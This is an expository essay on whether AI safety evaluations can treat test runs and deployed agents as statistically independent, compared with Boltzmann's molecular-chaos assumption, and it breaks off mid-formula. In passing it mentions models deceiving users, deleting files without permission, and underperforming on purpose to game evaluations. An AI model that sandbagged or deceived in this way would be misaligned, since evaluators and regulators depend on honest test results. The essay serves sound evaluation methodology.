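# Whether safety evaluations can assume independent samples when deployed AI models interact: a comparison with Boltzmann's molecular chaos

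## What does a safety evaluation assume when it treats its runs as independent?

A safety evaluation tests how often an AI model does something its developer wants to prevent, such as explaining how to make a weapon, deceiving a user or deleting files without permission. Developers, government institutes and outside researchers run these tests, and companies and regulators use the results to judge whether a model is safe enough to deploy. Most of the calculations behind the results treat the runs as independent draws from one distribution, like repeated throws of one die. Estimates of risk after release often make the same assumption about thousands of copies of the model working at the same time.

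Physics has a well-studied assumption of the same kind, called molecular chaos. In 1872 Ludwig Boltzmann derived an equation for the behaviour of a gas by assuming that the velocities of two molecules about to collide are uncorrelated. Collisions create correlations, so the assumption cannot be exactly true, but it works very well for a thin gas. AI agents also interact when they read each other's messages, edit the same files and leave notes that later agents find. Evaluators make more than one assumption when they treat these agents as independent, and how well independence works as an approximation depends on what those assumptions are.

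### From runs to a failure rate

A run is one attempt by a model at one test task, from its start to its scoring. Many tests give the model tools and let it act over many steps. These tests evaluate an agent, which is a running instance of the model with its own context and memory. Before the first run, the evaluator chooses the tasks, the wording of the prompts, the model's settings and the scoring rule. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to choose numbers of tasks and trials that balance statistical power (the chance of detecting a real difference) against cost. It deals mainly with tests of what models can do and leaves aside tests of what they tend to do, but both kinds calculate their results the same way.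 A grader, often another language model, marks each run. If 20 runs out of 1,000 fail, the failure rate is 2%.

That figure describes 1,000 completed runs. To infer anything about future runs, the evaluator needs a hypothesis about how runs arise, usually that they are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). "Identically distributed" means that every run has the same chance of failing. Tasks may still differ in difficulty, provided the evaluator draws them at random from one pool, because each run then has the same chance of failing before its task is known. "Independent" means that one run's outcome carries no information about another's, so someone who knows that the true failure rate is 2% learns nothing more about run 12 by looking at run 11.

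Suppose two agents each have a 2% chance of failing on a given day. These figures give the marginal distributions, which are the probabilities of what one agent does, ignoring the other. The joint distribution gives the probabilities of what they do together, including the chance that both fail. If the agents are independent, the joint distribution factorises, meaning it equals the product of the marginals, and both fail on 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of days. If they always fail together, the marginals are the same, but both fail on 2% of days, fifty times as often. Correlation measures where a pair lies between these cases. For two events with the same probability p, it equals (P(both) − p²) / (p(1 − p)), which is 0 for the independent pair, 1 for the pair that always fails together, and about 0.49 if both fail on 1% of days. Testing each agent alone, however many times, measures only the marginals.

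### What independence buys

Assuming that runs are independent lets evaluators calculate an error bar for the measured failure rate. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, and for n independent runs with failure rate p it is √(p(1 − p)/n). A 2% failure rate over 1,000 runs has a standard error of 0.44 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 1.1% to 2.9%.

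The variance of a sum is the sum of the separate variances plus a term for the covariance of each pair. The formula leaves out the pair terms because they are all zero if the runs are independent. But 1,000 runs form 499,500 pairs, so small correlations add up. If every pair had a correlation of 0.01, the variance would be 11 times as large, and the standard error would be about 1.5 points instead of 0.44. More runs would hardly help, because the standard error would never fall below 1.4 points no matter how many were added.

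A test with no failures calls for a different calculation. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 1,000 independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p is 0.3%, so 0.3% is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. (By the rule of three, the bound after n clean trials is about 3/n.) Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the same reasoning to work out which safety claims a clean result can support. Ruling out a 1% rate of harmful answers takes 299 clean prompts, and rarer harms are much harder to rule out. With 520 prompts, the size of the public test set AdvBench, a clean result is 77% as probable when the harm rate is 1 in 1,000 as when it is half that, so it barely helps distinguish the two rates.

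Kaur's results hold for "approximately independent" trials, and the upper bound can be much higher when trials are not independent. If the 1,000 runs consist of 100 repetitions of each of ten situations, and the model always does the same thing in the same situation, the evaluator has only ten observations. The upper bound after a clean test is then 26%, compared with 0.3% under the formula for independent runs.

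The same multiplication works in the other direction, from a known failure chance to future use. If a model fails once in 10,000 uses on average and the uses are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 uses is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or 63%. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general version, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), in which each user's query has its own probability of drawing out the bad behaviour. The expected number of failures in 10,000 uses is one, whatever the correlations. But if all the uses failed or succeeded together, the chance of seeing any failure would drop from 63% to 0.01%, and any failure would mean 10,000 failures. With independent uses, the probability of ten or more failures is only about one in nine million. A safety case that gives only the chance of "at least one failure" therefore looks better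 under strong dependence, even though a mass failure is more likely.

Evaluators also multiply probabilities to measure reliability. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents that talk to a simulated shopper or airline passenger while following a company's rules. It defines pass^k (read "pass hat k") as the chance that all k i.i.d. trials of a task succeed, averaged across tasks. This is stricter than pass@k, the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, which suits programming problems where a checker can pick out the good attempt. If c of n trials of a task succeed, the estimate of pass^k for that task is the number of ways to choose k of the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k of the n trials. Eight successes in ten trials give an estimated pass^2 of 28/45, or 62%.

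On the retail tasks, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, succeeded about 61% of the time on one trial and about 25% of the time on all eight. If the eight trials had been independent, each with a 61% chance of success, the second figure would have been about 2%. The actual figure is higher because the agent nearly always succeeded at some tasks and rarely at others. Trials of one task can be independent of each other even when trials pooled across tasks are correlated, because a success suggests that the task was easy. Yao and colleagues' metric correctly accounts for this by multiplying within each task and then averaging across tasks. *CAST* (2026), a paper on training tool-using agents, still uses the metric and defines it through "independently sampled executions" of a task.

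### Three claims in one abbreviation

When an evaluator calls runs i.i.d. and then draws a conclusion about deployment, up to three separate claims are in play:

- Test runs are independent of each other.
- Deployed agents are independent of each other.
- An agent in deployment has the same marginal distribution as it had in the test.

Any one of these can be false while the other two are true. The calculations above lean on them differently.

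| Calculation | Independent test runs? | Independent deployed agents? | Same marginal in deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error of 0.44 points on a 2% failure rate | Needed | Not needed | Needed only to apply the rate to deployment |
| Upper bound of 0.3% after 1,000 clean runs | Needed | Not needed | Needed only to apply the bound to deployment |
| 63% chance of a failure in 10,000 uses | Needed if the 1-in-10,000 rate comes with error bars from a test | Needed | Needed if the rate comes from a test |
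| pass^8 of 25% | Needed within each task | Needed only to predict eight real conversations | Needed only to predict eight real conversations |

Even when all three claims hold, a test can be much too small for the deployment it is meant to cover. A model that completes 1,000 test runs without a failure may still have a failure rate as high as 0.3%, which would produce about 30 failures in 10,000 independent uses.

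The two claims about deployment are easy to confuse, but they call for different remedies. Take 100 agents that each failed 2% of the time when tested alone. Suppose each still fails on 2% of days in deployment, but they all fail on the same days. The average is two failures a day, which matches the test, but all 100 agents fail on 2% of days and none fail on the rest. Now suppose the agents stay independent, but real users ask for things the test never included, and each agent fails on 6% of days. There are then about six failures a day, spread out over time, with no day of mass failure. A company that tracked only its average failure rate would notice the second problem quickly but could miss the first for weeks.

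Evaluators have paid more attention to whether the marginal distribution carries over to deployment. Under the International Network's guidance, tests should have "external validity", meaning that their conditions should be as close as practical to those of real use. Kaur lists a similar requirement, that test inputs represent deployment inputs, along with a sufficient sample and evidence that good behaviour extends beyond the particular prompts tested. These requirements concern one model and its inputs. But an agent's inputs in deployment can include other agents' outputs, so a change in the agents it interacts with can change its marginal distribution, just as a change in its users can.

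### Where statisticians have already dropped independence

Specialists stopped assuming some time ago that the questions within a test are independent. The best-known early guide is *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), by Evan Miller of the AI company Anthropic. It treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions, which justifies the standard-error formula above. But some tests group their questions. DROP, a reading test, asks many questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands a passage tends to get several of them wrong. For grouped questions, Miller uses the clustered standard error, which adds back the covariance between questions in the same group but still treats the groups as independent. For Anthropic models on DROP, it was 1.34 points, three times the 0.44 from the ordinary formula. On RACE-H, another reading test,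 the correction was only 10%, so the size of the problem depends on the test.

Repeated answers raise the same difficulty. An evaluator who wants 1,000 runs may put 100 questions to a model ten times each, but Miller warns against pooling the answers as if they were 1,000 independent draws. If question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, as in one of his examples, ten answers to each of 100 questions have a standard error of 3.2 points, twice what the formula for 1,000 independent runs gives. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. If only those 100 questions matter, the choice of questions adds no uncertainty, and the standard error falls from 3.2 to 1.3 points. For safety, accuracy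 on the wider universe nearly always matters more, because attackers are unlikely to limit themselves to a benchmark's exact prompts.

Published work still treats related responses as independent. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Google's Gemini models, did so when it ran its tests on 8,830 responses that all came from the same 350 prompts. The paper's own correction shows that these responses carry about as much information as 1,716 independent ones, and that the reported intervals are roughly 2.3 times too narrow. The main findings hold after the correction. The formulas for it are decades old, and *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing models, attributes their neglect to the lack of a standard tool.

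*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measures the error caused by treating related test problems as independent. Qiu repeatedly drew tests of 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made by filling templates with different names and numbers. A small language model's scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates with ten variants each. The ordinary 95% interval was about equally wide in both cases, so it contained the true score only 51% of the time in the ten-template tests.

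Survey statisticians calculate this with a formula called the design effect. With m questions per group and a correlation of ρ within groups, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Qiu found a ρ of about 0.74 for the mathematics templates. For SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 programming tasks come from 12 software projects, ρ was typically only about 0.03, but 40 tasks from two projects still gave only as much information as about 26 tasks drawn at random. Qiu recommends estimating ρ from earlier results before running a test and widening the intervals to match. This worked well for scores on a single attempt and poorly for pass@16.

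Safety tests are also often small, because long agent tasks are expensive, and small samples can make the usual confidence intervals unreliable even when the runs are independent. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests with known true scores. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did worse. These intervals also shrink to zero width when a model never fails, which would wrongly imply that the test had proved the model perfectly safe. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian interval, which both avoid this problem. For 1,000 runs without a failure, the Wilson interval for the failure rate extends from zero to about 0.4%. When they simulated grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that accounted for the groups gave intervals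 of the right width at every sample size. Clustered standard errors, Miller's remedy, were too small when data were scarce.

Hierarchical models take this approach further by estimating several levels at once (repeated answers within questions, questions within topics, topics within a whole test) and letting each part of the data inform the others. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, built such a framework at the UK AI Security Institute to work even for tests with 20 or fewer data points. They criticize safety policies that compare a single score with a fixed threshold, because a policy with a 25% threshold could treat 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as alarming even when the uncertainty is wider than the gap between them. NIST recommends a related family of statistical models, which it tried on results from 22 language models, and asks evaluators to disclose the assumptions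 behind whichever method they choose. The statistical models often give narrower intervals than simple averages do, but they require more assumptions.

Forecasts of rare behaviour go furthest in extending test results to deployment. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, estimate the probability that each test query draws out a harmful response, even if no harmful response has yet appeared. They fit a line to the ten riskiest queries and extend it to estimate how risky the worst query will be in a much larger set. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, their forecasts of misuse came within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time, which is useful accuracy for events that a test of ordinary size would probably miss. The method doesn't assume that every query carries the same risk, but it does assume that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as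 those in the test, as Jones and colleagues state openly. Where they combine the risks into one figure, they also assume that the responses are independent. They did not study what happens when the distribution shifts, and they note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

All of these corrections require some variation between groups. In Qiu's most extreme case, all 40 programming tasks came from a single project, and a standard method that estimates uncertainty by resampling whole projects produced intervals that never contained the true score. With only one group, every resample is the same, so the method cannot measure the effect of whatever the group's members have in common. The same limit applies to the model being tested. *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025) quotes a comment by Ted Sanders of OpenAI that even "sample size" is ambiguous for a test with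 three topics, 150 questions, ten answers to each question and one trained model. Having only one trained model is the difficulty for deployment, where every copy of that model runs on the same weights.

When agents act on a shared environment, one run can also change the conditions of the next. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, note that an evaluator can still compute pass^k in that case, but the result is no longer the probability that k independent trials all succeed. Few safety arguments state such conditions. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, proposed that regulators require developers to publish and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations. Their starting list of assumptions covers overlooked threats, unrepresentative tasks and models that underperform on purpose, but not the independence of test runs or of deployed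 agents.

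## What did Boltzmann assume about colliding molecules, and why do collisions create correlations?

Boltzmann also did not state his independence assumption. His 1872 paper depends on a formula for how often molecules collide, which he gave without a derivation because he found the result "so simple that one might almost say it is self-evident" (translated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Boltzmann's Work in Statistical Physics*, 2004). The formula holds only under molecular chaos, when molecules about to collide have uncorrelated velocities. Brown and Myrvold (2008), in *Boltzmann's H-theorem, its limitations, and the birth of (fully) statistical mechanics*, point out that he neither named nor justified this condition. Paul and Tatiana Ehrenfest named it the Stosszahlansatz (roughly, "assumption about the number of collisions") in 1912.

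### Why the collision rate depends on pairs

A litre of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, far too many to follow one by one. Kinetic theory, which explains the behaviour of gases through the motion of their molecules, instead uses a one-particle distribution, f(x, v, t). Multiplying f by a small volume of space and a small range of velocities gives the number of molecules near position x with a velocity close to v at time t. The gas's density, temperature and rate of flow can all be calculated from f. For a molecule, f plays the same role as the marginal distribution does for an agent.

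Between collisions, molecules move in straight lines, so f alone determines how f changes. The effect of collisions depends on how many pairs of molecules are in a position to collide, which f alone doesn't determine. The two-particle distribution, f₂, gives the number of pairs with each combination of positions and velocities. Suppose half the molecules in a gas are fast and half are slow. If they meet at random, half of the approaching pairs consist of one fast and one slow molecule. If fast molecules only approached fast ones, and slow molecules slow ones, there would be no mixed pairs, but f would be the same.

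Boltzmann needed a way to count collisions from f alone. Brown and Myrvold explain his method in the form the Ehrenfests gave it. Take all the molecules with velocity v₁ as targets. Relative to molecules with velocity v, each target sweeps out a thin cylinder in a short time, and any molecule with velocity v inside a cylinder will hit the target. Boltzmann took the number inside to be the total volume of the cylinders times the average density of such molecules in the whole gas. In other words, the space just ahead of a molecule is as crowded as anywhere else. For pairs about to collide, this amounts to

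f₂(v, v₁) = f(v) f(v₁).

So the joint distribution factorises only for pairs about to collide. These are a tiny fraction of all pairs, and they could be strongly correlated even if the velocities of all pairs, taken together, showed no correlation. Brown and Myrvold note that Kerson Huang's 1963 textbook assumes independence for all pairs taken together, which does not guarantee it for pairs about to collide.

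The exact equation for f contains f₂, the exact equation for f₂ contains a three-particle distribution, and so on up to the whole gas. Physicists call this chain the BBGKY hierarchy, after the initials of five people who developed it. Molecular chaos ends the chain at the first equation, because its product formula gives f₂ for the colliding pairs in terms of f. *Is the Boltzmann equation reversible?* (2020) lists another assumption that usually goes unstated, the law of large numbers. Independence fixes the expected number of collisions, but the gas must also have enough molecules for the actual number to stay close to it.

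### The equation, term by term

Deng, Hani and Ma (2024), in *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard sphere dynamics*, write the equation for hard spheres, which behave like tiny billiard balls, as

∂f/∂t + v·∇ₓf = ∫∫ [(v − v₁)·ω]₊ (f′f₁′ − f f₁) dω dv₁

- ∂f/∂t is the rate of change in the number of molecules with velocity v at a given place.
- v·∇ₓf accounts for molecules that drift into or out of that place without colliding.
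- The double integral adds up collisions with partners of every velocity v₁ and for every direction ω of the line of centres, which joins the middles of two touching spheres.
- [(v − v₁)·ω]₊ is the speed at which the two spheres approach each other along that line. The small plus sign means that it counts as zero if they are moving apart.
- f f₁ is short for f(v) f(v₁). It counts the collisions that knock a molecule out of velocity v, so it has a minus sign.
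- f′f₁′ is short for f(v′) f(v₁′). It counts the collisions that bring a molecule to velocity v.

Molecular chaos enters through the two products, since an exact equation would have f₂ in both places. The velocities with primes come from the rule for a collision between equal spheres:

v′ = v − ((v − v₁)·ω)ω and v₁′ = v₁ + ((v − v₁)·ω)ω.

In words, the spheres swap the parts of their velocities that point along the line joining their centres and keep the parts at right angles to it.

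### One collision worked through

Two equal discs slide towards each other on a flat surface. Disc 1 has velocity (a, 0) and disc 2 has velocity (0, b). Two separate coin tosses decide whether a is 1 or 3 and whether b is 1 or 3, so the two velocities are independent. Let the line of centres always lie along the diagonal, in the direction (1, 1)/√2. (If a is larger than b, disc 1 is the one behind on this line, and if b is larger, disc 2 is. Otherwise they would be moving apart.) The collision rule then gives

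disc 1: ((a + b)/2, (b − a)/2)

disc 2: ((a − b)/2, (a + b)/2)

The x-components add up to a and the y-components to b, as they did before the collision, so momentum is the same. The square of each disc's speed is now (a² + b²)/2, so the two squares still add up to a² + b², and energy is the same too. The four equally likely cases are:

| a, b | Disc 1 before | Disc 2 before | Disc 1 after | Disc 2 after |
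|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1, 3 | (1, 0) | (0, 3) | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| 3, 1 | (3, 0) | (0, 1) | (2, −1) | (1, 2) |
| 3, 3 | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | (3, 0) | (0, 3) |

After the collision, the x-component of disc 1's velocity always equals the y-component of disc 2's. Each equals 3 in a quarter of cases, so both equal 3 in a quarter of cases. If they were independent, both would equal 3 in only one case out of 16. Measuring one disc's full velocity is enough to work out the other's exactly.

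When a = b, the discs graze each other and neither velocity changes. The Boltzmann equation gives such passes no weight because the discs have no approach speed along the line of centres. The example includes them so that a and b stay independent.

The swap correlates the discs' velocities. Before the collision, both parts of disc 1's velocity (along the line of centres and across it) depend on a, and both parts of disc 2's depend on b. The discs then exchange the parts along the line, so the two parts that depend on a now belong to different discs, as do the two that depend on b.

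Thermal equilibrium is an exception. There f(v) = A exp(−|v|²/B), where A is a constant and B is proportional to the temperature. With this distribution, the two parts of a molecule's velocity are already independent, so swapping one of them creates no correlation between molecules. The product f(v) f(v₁) equals A² exp(−(|v|² + |v₁|²)/B), which depends only on the sum of the squared speeds. Collisions leave that sum unchanged, so f′f₁′ = f f₁. The product form therefore still holds after the collision, and the right-hand side of the Boltzmann equation is zero.

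### From Maxwell to the H-theorem

James Clerk Maxwell derived the equilibrium distribution in 1860 from a different independence assumption. He took the three components of a single molecule's velocity to be independent, and all directions of motion to be equally likely. Only a bell curve for each component satisfies both conditions. He assumed independence because the components are at right angles to each other. *Maxwell and the normal distribution* (Gyenis, 2017) suggests that he may have confused two meanings of "independent". Right angles ensure that any value of one component can occur with any value of another, but the value of one can still affect how likely each value of another is.

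In 1867 Maxwell replaced this argument with one about collisions. He reasoned that collisions should leave an equilibrium distribution unchanged, and he counted them by multiplying f(v) by f(v₁). Boltzmann adopted this method in 1868. Both applied the product to the velocities before a collision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this choice treated the two directions of time differently, but nobody noticed until the 1890s.

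Boltzmann's 1872 paper went further and asked what happens to a gas that is not in equilibrium. For a gas with the same density everywhere, he defined a quantity now called H:

H = ∫ f ln f dv

H is large when the molecules' velocities bunch together and small when they spread out. Apart from a constant factor, minus H serves as the entropy of the gas. Boltzmann's H-theorem states that dH/dt ≤ 0, so H can never rise. To prove it, one can use the Boltzmann equation and the symmetry of the collision rule to write

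dH/dt = −¼ ∫∫∫ [(v − v₁)·ω]₊ (f′f₁′ − f f₁) ln(f′f₁′ / f f₁) dω dv₁ dv.

The difference and the logarithm are both positive when f′f₁′ is larger than f f₁ and both negative when it is smaller, so their product is never negative. The minus sign in front of the product means that H falls or stays constant. It stays constant only when f′f₁′ = f f₁ for every collision, which is the case for Maxwell's distribution. Boltzmann concluded that he had rigorously proved that a gas must approach this distribution from any starting state.

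The two discs show where the fall in H comes from. Before they collide, each disc has two equally likely velocities, or one bit of uncertainty, which makes two bits in total. Afterwards each disc has four equally likely velocities, so the separate uncertainties add up to four bits. But the pair still has only four possible states, so its joint uncertainty remains two bits. The difference of two bits is the correlation between the discs. Because H is calculated from f, which describes molecules one at a time, H does not include this correlation, and the gas appears to have become more disordered. *The correlation production in thermodynamics* (2018) likewise identifies the growth of entropy in a gas with the growth of correlations between its molecules.

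### Loschmidt's objection

In an 1876 paper about the temperature of a column of gas, Josef Loschmidt mentioned in passing a difficulty with Boltzmann's argument. If one molecule in a container is moving and all the others lie still on the bottom, enough collisions will spread the motion to all of them. If every velocity were then reversed at once, the molecules would retrace their paths until a single one had all the energy again, because Newton's laws work equally well in both directions of time. Reversing the velocities does not change H, so if H fell as the motion spread, it must rise as the molecules retrace their paths. Mechanics alone therefore cannot imply that H never rises.

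Boltzmann replied in 1877 that initial states from which H rises are so improbable that physicists can ignore them. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this "far from satisfactory". Any reasonable way of assigning probabilities should make a reversed state as probable as the state it came from. Ignoring the reversed states as improbable would therefore mean ignoring all states outside equilibrium, and the theorem would then apply only where H is already constant.

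The debate resumed in *Nature* in 1894, when E. P. Culverwell asked what the H-theorem proves. Samuel Burbury answered that the proof needs an extra condition. He repeated in an 1895 letter, *Boltzmann's Minimum Function*, that this condition "could not apply to the reversed motion". His condition was not quite the same as molecular chaos, but George Bryan pointed out in the same debate that Boltzmann's own assumption also changes when time runs backwards. That assumption holds for molecules about to collide but not for molecules that have just collided.

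This answers Loschmidt's objection, because in the reversed gas, molecules that have just collided are about to collide again, so their velocities are correlated and Boltzmann's equation does not apply. Reversing the final velocities in the third row of the table, for example, gives discs with velocities (−2, 1) and (−1, −2), which collide and leave with (−3, 0) and (0, −1). Across all four reversed rows, the incoming velocities are completely dependent and the outgoing ones are independent. The product formula would predict 16 equally likely incoming combinations, but only four occur. The sum of the two discs' separate uncertainties falls from four bits to two in the collision, so H rises, as Loschmidt said.

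In 1958 the mathematician Harold Grad described the pairs of molecules for which the product form fails as, roughly, those that have recently collided (quoted in Dekkers and Landsman, 2025, *Irreversibility and randomness*). While the gas runs forward, these molecules are moving apart, so their correlation does not affect the count of new collisions. If the motion is reversed, the same pairs are about to collide, and their correlation does affect the count.

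Molecular chaos need not be limited to equilibrium, even though collisions create correlations. Brown and Myrvold reject the contrary argument, which they find in a 2005 book by Michael Lockwood, that because mechanics is reversible, correlations must exist before collisions as well. Burbury had shown something weaker, that the H-theorem can apply to both the forward and the reversed motion "only on condition that it has no effect on either". The condition could therefore still hold in one direction only for a gas outside equilibrium. Brown and Myrvold describe a 1991 simulation in which 2,000 particles, all moving the same way at first, bounced off 500 fixed square obstacles. The particles typically took about 100 steps to reach equilibrium. Averaged over 50 simulations, no more than 2% of the particles violated the assumption corresponding to molecular chaos at any step, including those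 first 100. The model is much simpler than a gas, since its particles never hit each other, but it is enough to refute the general claim that such an assumption can hold only in equilibrium.

### How the direction of time gets in

If Boltzmann had applied the product formula to velocities after collisions, the collision term would have had the opposite sign and he would have proved that H never falls. The laws of mechanics provide no reason to prefer either assumption. His theory therefore got its direction of time from his choice of which velocities to treat as independent. *Coagulation and diffusion* (2014) describes the resulting chaos as "one-sided" because it supports statistical predictions about the molecules' future but not their past.

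Boltzmann had to assume molecular chaos at every moment, but modern derivations assume independence only at the start. Deng and colleagues have proved that in a sufficiently thin gas, this independence approximately holds for as long as the Boltzmann equation has a solution. They assume that each molecule's initial position and velocity are drawn from the same distribution, independently of the other molecules', except that no two molecules may overlap. This closely resembles the starting condition evaluators use for test runs.

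Independence at the start does not explain why time has a direction. Dekkers and Landsman point out that a physicist who begins with independent molecules and calculates backwards will find that H falls towards the past as well. The one-way behaviour appears only because people apply the condition at the beginning of a process and calculate forwards. They consider it a major open problem why real gases start out this way. *In Praise of Clausius Entropy* (2020) proposes that molecules are independent only before they collide because collisions cause the correlations. This explanation fits the ordinary picture of a collision, but it treats the difference between cause and effect as fundamental, and the equations of mechanics contain no such difference.

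*Probability and Irreversibility in Modern Statistical Mechanics* (2021) notes that a thin gas that starts with no correlations soon develops some. If these correlations were negligible at all times, the Boltzmann equation would lose its collision term. The equation requires only that molecules about to collide with each other be uncorrelated. Even this cannot hold forever in an isolated gas. Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 that such a system almost always returns close to its initial state eventually, so H must rise again, although for a real gas this would take far longer than the age of the universe.

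Burbury doubted that molecular chaos would last even over ordinary timescales unless constant outside disturbances kept restoring it. Boltzmann argued that it would very probably maintain itself in a large gas whose molecules travel much further between collisions than the distance to their nearest neighbours.

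## Why does the assumption still work for a thin gas?

Mathematicians have since proved that Boltzmann was right about thin gases. Collisions correlate molecules, often strongly, but the Boltzmann equation requires independence only between molecules that are about to collide. In a thin gas, two such molecules have almost never collided with each other before, and their earlier collisions with other molecules almost never correlate them either.

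### What counts as thin

Let N be the number of molecules, ε each molecule's diameter as a fraction of the container's width, and d the number of dimensions. The Boltzmann-Grad scaling describes a sequence of gases in which N grows and ε shrinks while Nε^(d−1) stays fixed, usually at 1. In three dimensions, halving the diameter therefore requires four times as many molecules.

*Dynamics of dilute gases*, by Bodineau, Gallagher and colleagues, explains the exponent geometrically. A molecule that travels a distance of 1 sweeps out a tube of length 1 and cross-section about ε^(d−1). In a container of volume 1, the tube contains on average about Nε^(d−1) other molecules, which equals one. Each molecule therefore has about one collision per unit of distance, however large N becomes. But together the molecules fill only about Nε^d of the container, which equals ε and approaches zero as N grows.

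With ε = 10⁻³, for instance, a three-dimensional gas has a million molecules, which fill roughly a thousandth of the container. With ε = 10⁻⁶, it has a trillion, which fill roughly a millionth. A molecule in the thinner gas collides just as often, but it is a million times less likely to collide with any particular partner.

### Recollisions

After two molecules collide in open space, they fly apart in straight lines. They can collide again only if other molecules deflect at least one of them back towards the other.

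A rough estimate for three dimensions shows how rare this is. Suppose molecule 1 travels a distance r after hitting molecule 2 and then hits a third molecule. By now molecule 2 is also about r away, so it covers a fraction of about (ε/r)² of the directions in which molecule 1 might bounce. If r is 1, the chance of bouncing back into molecule 2 is about ε². The chance is better when r is small, but molecule 1 rarely meets a third molecule so soon: the probability of meeting one between r and r + dr is about dr. Adding up all distances from ε to 1 gives

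∫ (ε/r)² dr ≈ ε.

If ε = 10⁻⁶, about one collision in a million leads to a second collision of this kind. This estimate is consistent with the result of Bodineau and colleagues, who bound the error of the Boltzmann equation over short times by a constant times ε^α, for any α below 1.

Earlier collisions can also link two molecules that have never hit each other. If molecule 1 hits 2, then 2 hits 3 and 3 hits 4, the velocity of molecule 4 depends partly on the original velocity of molecule 1. If 1 and 4 then collide, their velocities just before the collision are not independent. A collision between molecules already linked by earlier collisions, directly or through other molecules, is called a recollision.

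A graph makes recollisions easy to count. Draw a vertex (a dot) for each molecule and an edge (a line) for each collision. A connected component is a set of vertices joined by edges, and a vertex without edges is a component by itself. The number of independent cycles in the graph is

edges − vertices + connected components.

For the four molecules above, the count goes as follows:

| Latest collision | Edges | Vertices | Components | Independent cycles |
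|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

A collision between molecules from different components adds one edge and merges two components, so the number of independent cycles stays the same. A recollision, which is a collision between molecules already in the same component, adds an edge without merging components, so the number rises by one. The number of independent cycles therefore equals the number of recollisions. If it is zero, every collision has brought together two molecules with separate pasts.

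Deng and colleagues count recollisions the same way, but draw the collisions as vertices and the flights between them as edges. A molecule with k collisions makes k − 1 flights between them. Each collision involves two molecules, so n collisions among p molecules leave 2n − p flights. Both drawings therefore give the same count, because (2n − p) − n + components equals n − p + components.

### Lanford's theorem

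In 1975 Oscar Lanford proved that a gas of hard spheres follows the Boltzmann equation for a short time. *Statistical dynamics of a hard sphere gas* (Bodineau, Gallagher and colleagues, 2020) states the theorem for spheres that start out independent and identically distributed, except that no two may overlap. In the Boltzmann-Grad limit, the distribution of one sphere converges to the solution f of the Boltzmann equation. For any fixed number of spheres, the joint distribution converges to a product of copies of f at almost every combination of positions and velocities.

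Lanford's proof follows a molecule's history backwards. The molecule flies back to its latest collision, where a second molecule joins the history. Both then fly back until one reaches an earlier collision, where a third joins, and so on until time zero, when all the molecules are independent. (Strictly, these histories are terms in a series, and some include encounters without a deflection.) The proof compares each history with an ideal version in which the molecules are points, so those already in the history cannot collide with each other again. The two versions stay close unless such a recollision occurs, and the total probability of histories with recollisions approaches zero as the gas gets thinner.

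The series also limits the theorem to short times. A history with n collisions can branch in n! ways, and its ordered collision times fill a volume of tⁿ/n!. The factorials cancel, leaving a bound of the form (Ct)ⁿ, where C depends on the initial distribution. The sum of these bounds over all n is finite only if t is less than 1/C, which is a small fraction of the mean free time (the average time between a molecule's collisions). In ordinary air, the mean free time is less than a billionth of a second.

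Even in the short time Lanford's proof covers, a gas of a trillion molecules can have a hundred billion collisions, and H is already falling, though the gas is still far from equilibrium. Bodineau and colleagues do not expect the physics to change after that time. Lanford's bound leaves out the cancellation between collisions that bring molecules to a velocity and collisions that knock them out of it. Engineers apply the Boltzmann equation over much longer times, for example to spacecraft re-entering the atmosphere.

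The proof also shows that the product formula fails for pairs of molecules whose paths meet when traced backwards. These pairs stay strongly correlated however thin the gas becomes, but their share of all possible positions and velocities shrinks toward zero, and they are moving apart.

For almost fifty years, proofs that held for longer than Lanford's time covered only special cases, such as a thin cloud expanding into a vacuum or a few tagged molecules in a gas at equilibrium. *Cumulants of the Rayleigh gas mixture model* (2026) attributes the difficulty to growing correlations, which weaken the estimates of independence until those estimates can no longer control recollisions.

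### The long-time theorem

In 2024 Deng and colleagues removed the limit on time. Write z for a molecule's position and velocity together, and f_s for the joint distribution of s molecules. They proved that

∫ |f_s(t, z₁, …, z_s) − f(t, z₁) ⋯ f(t, z_s)| dz₁ ⋯ dz_s ≤ ε^θ

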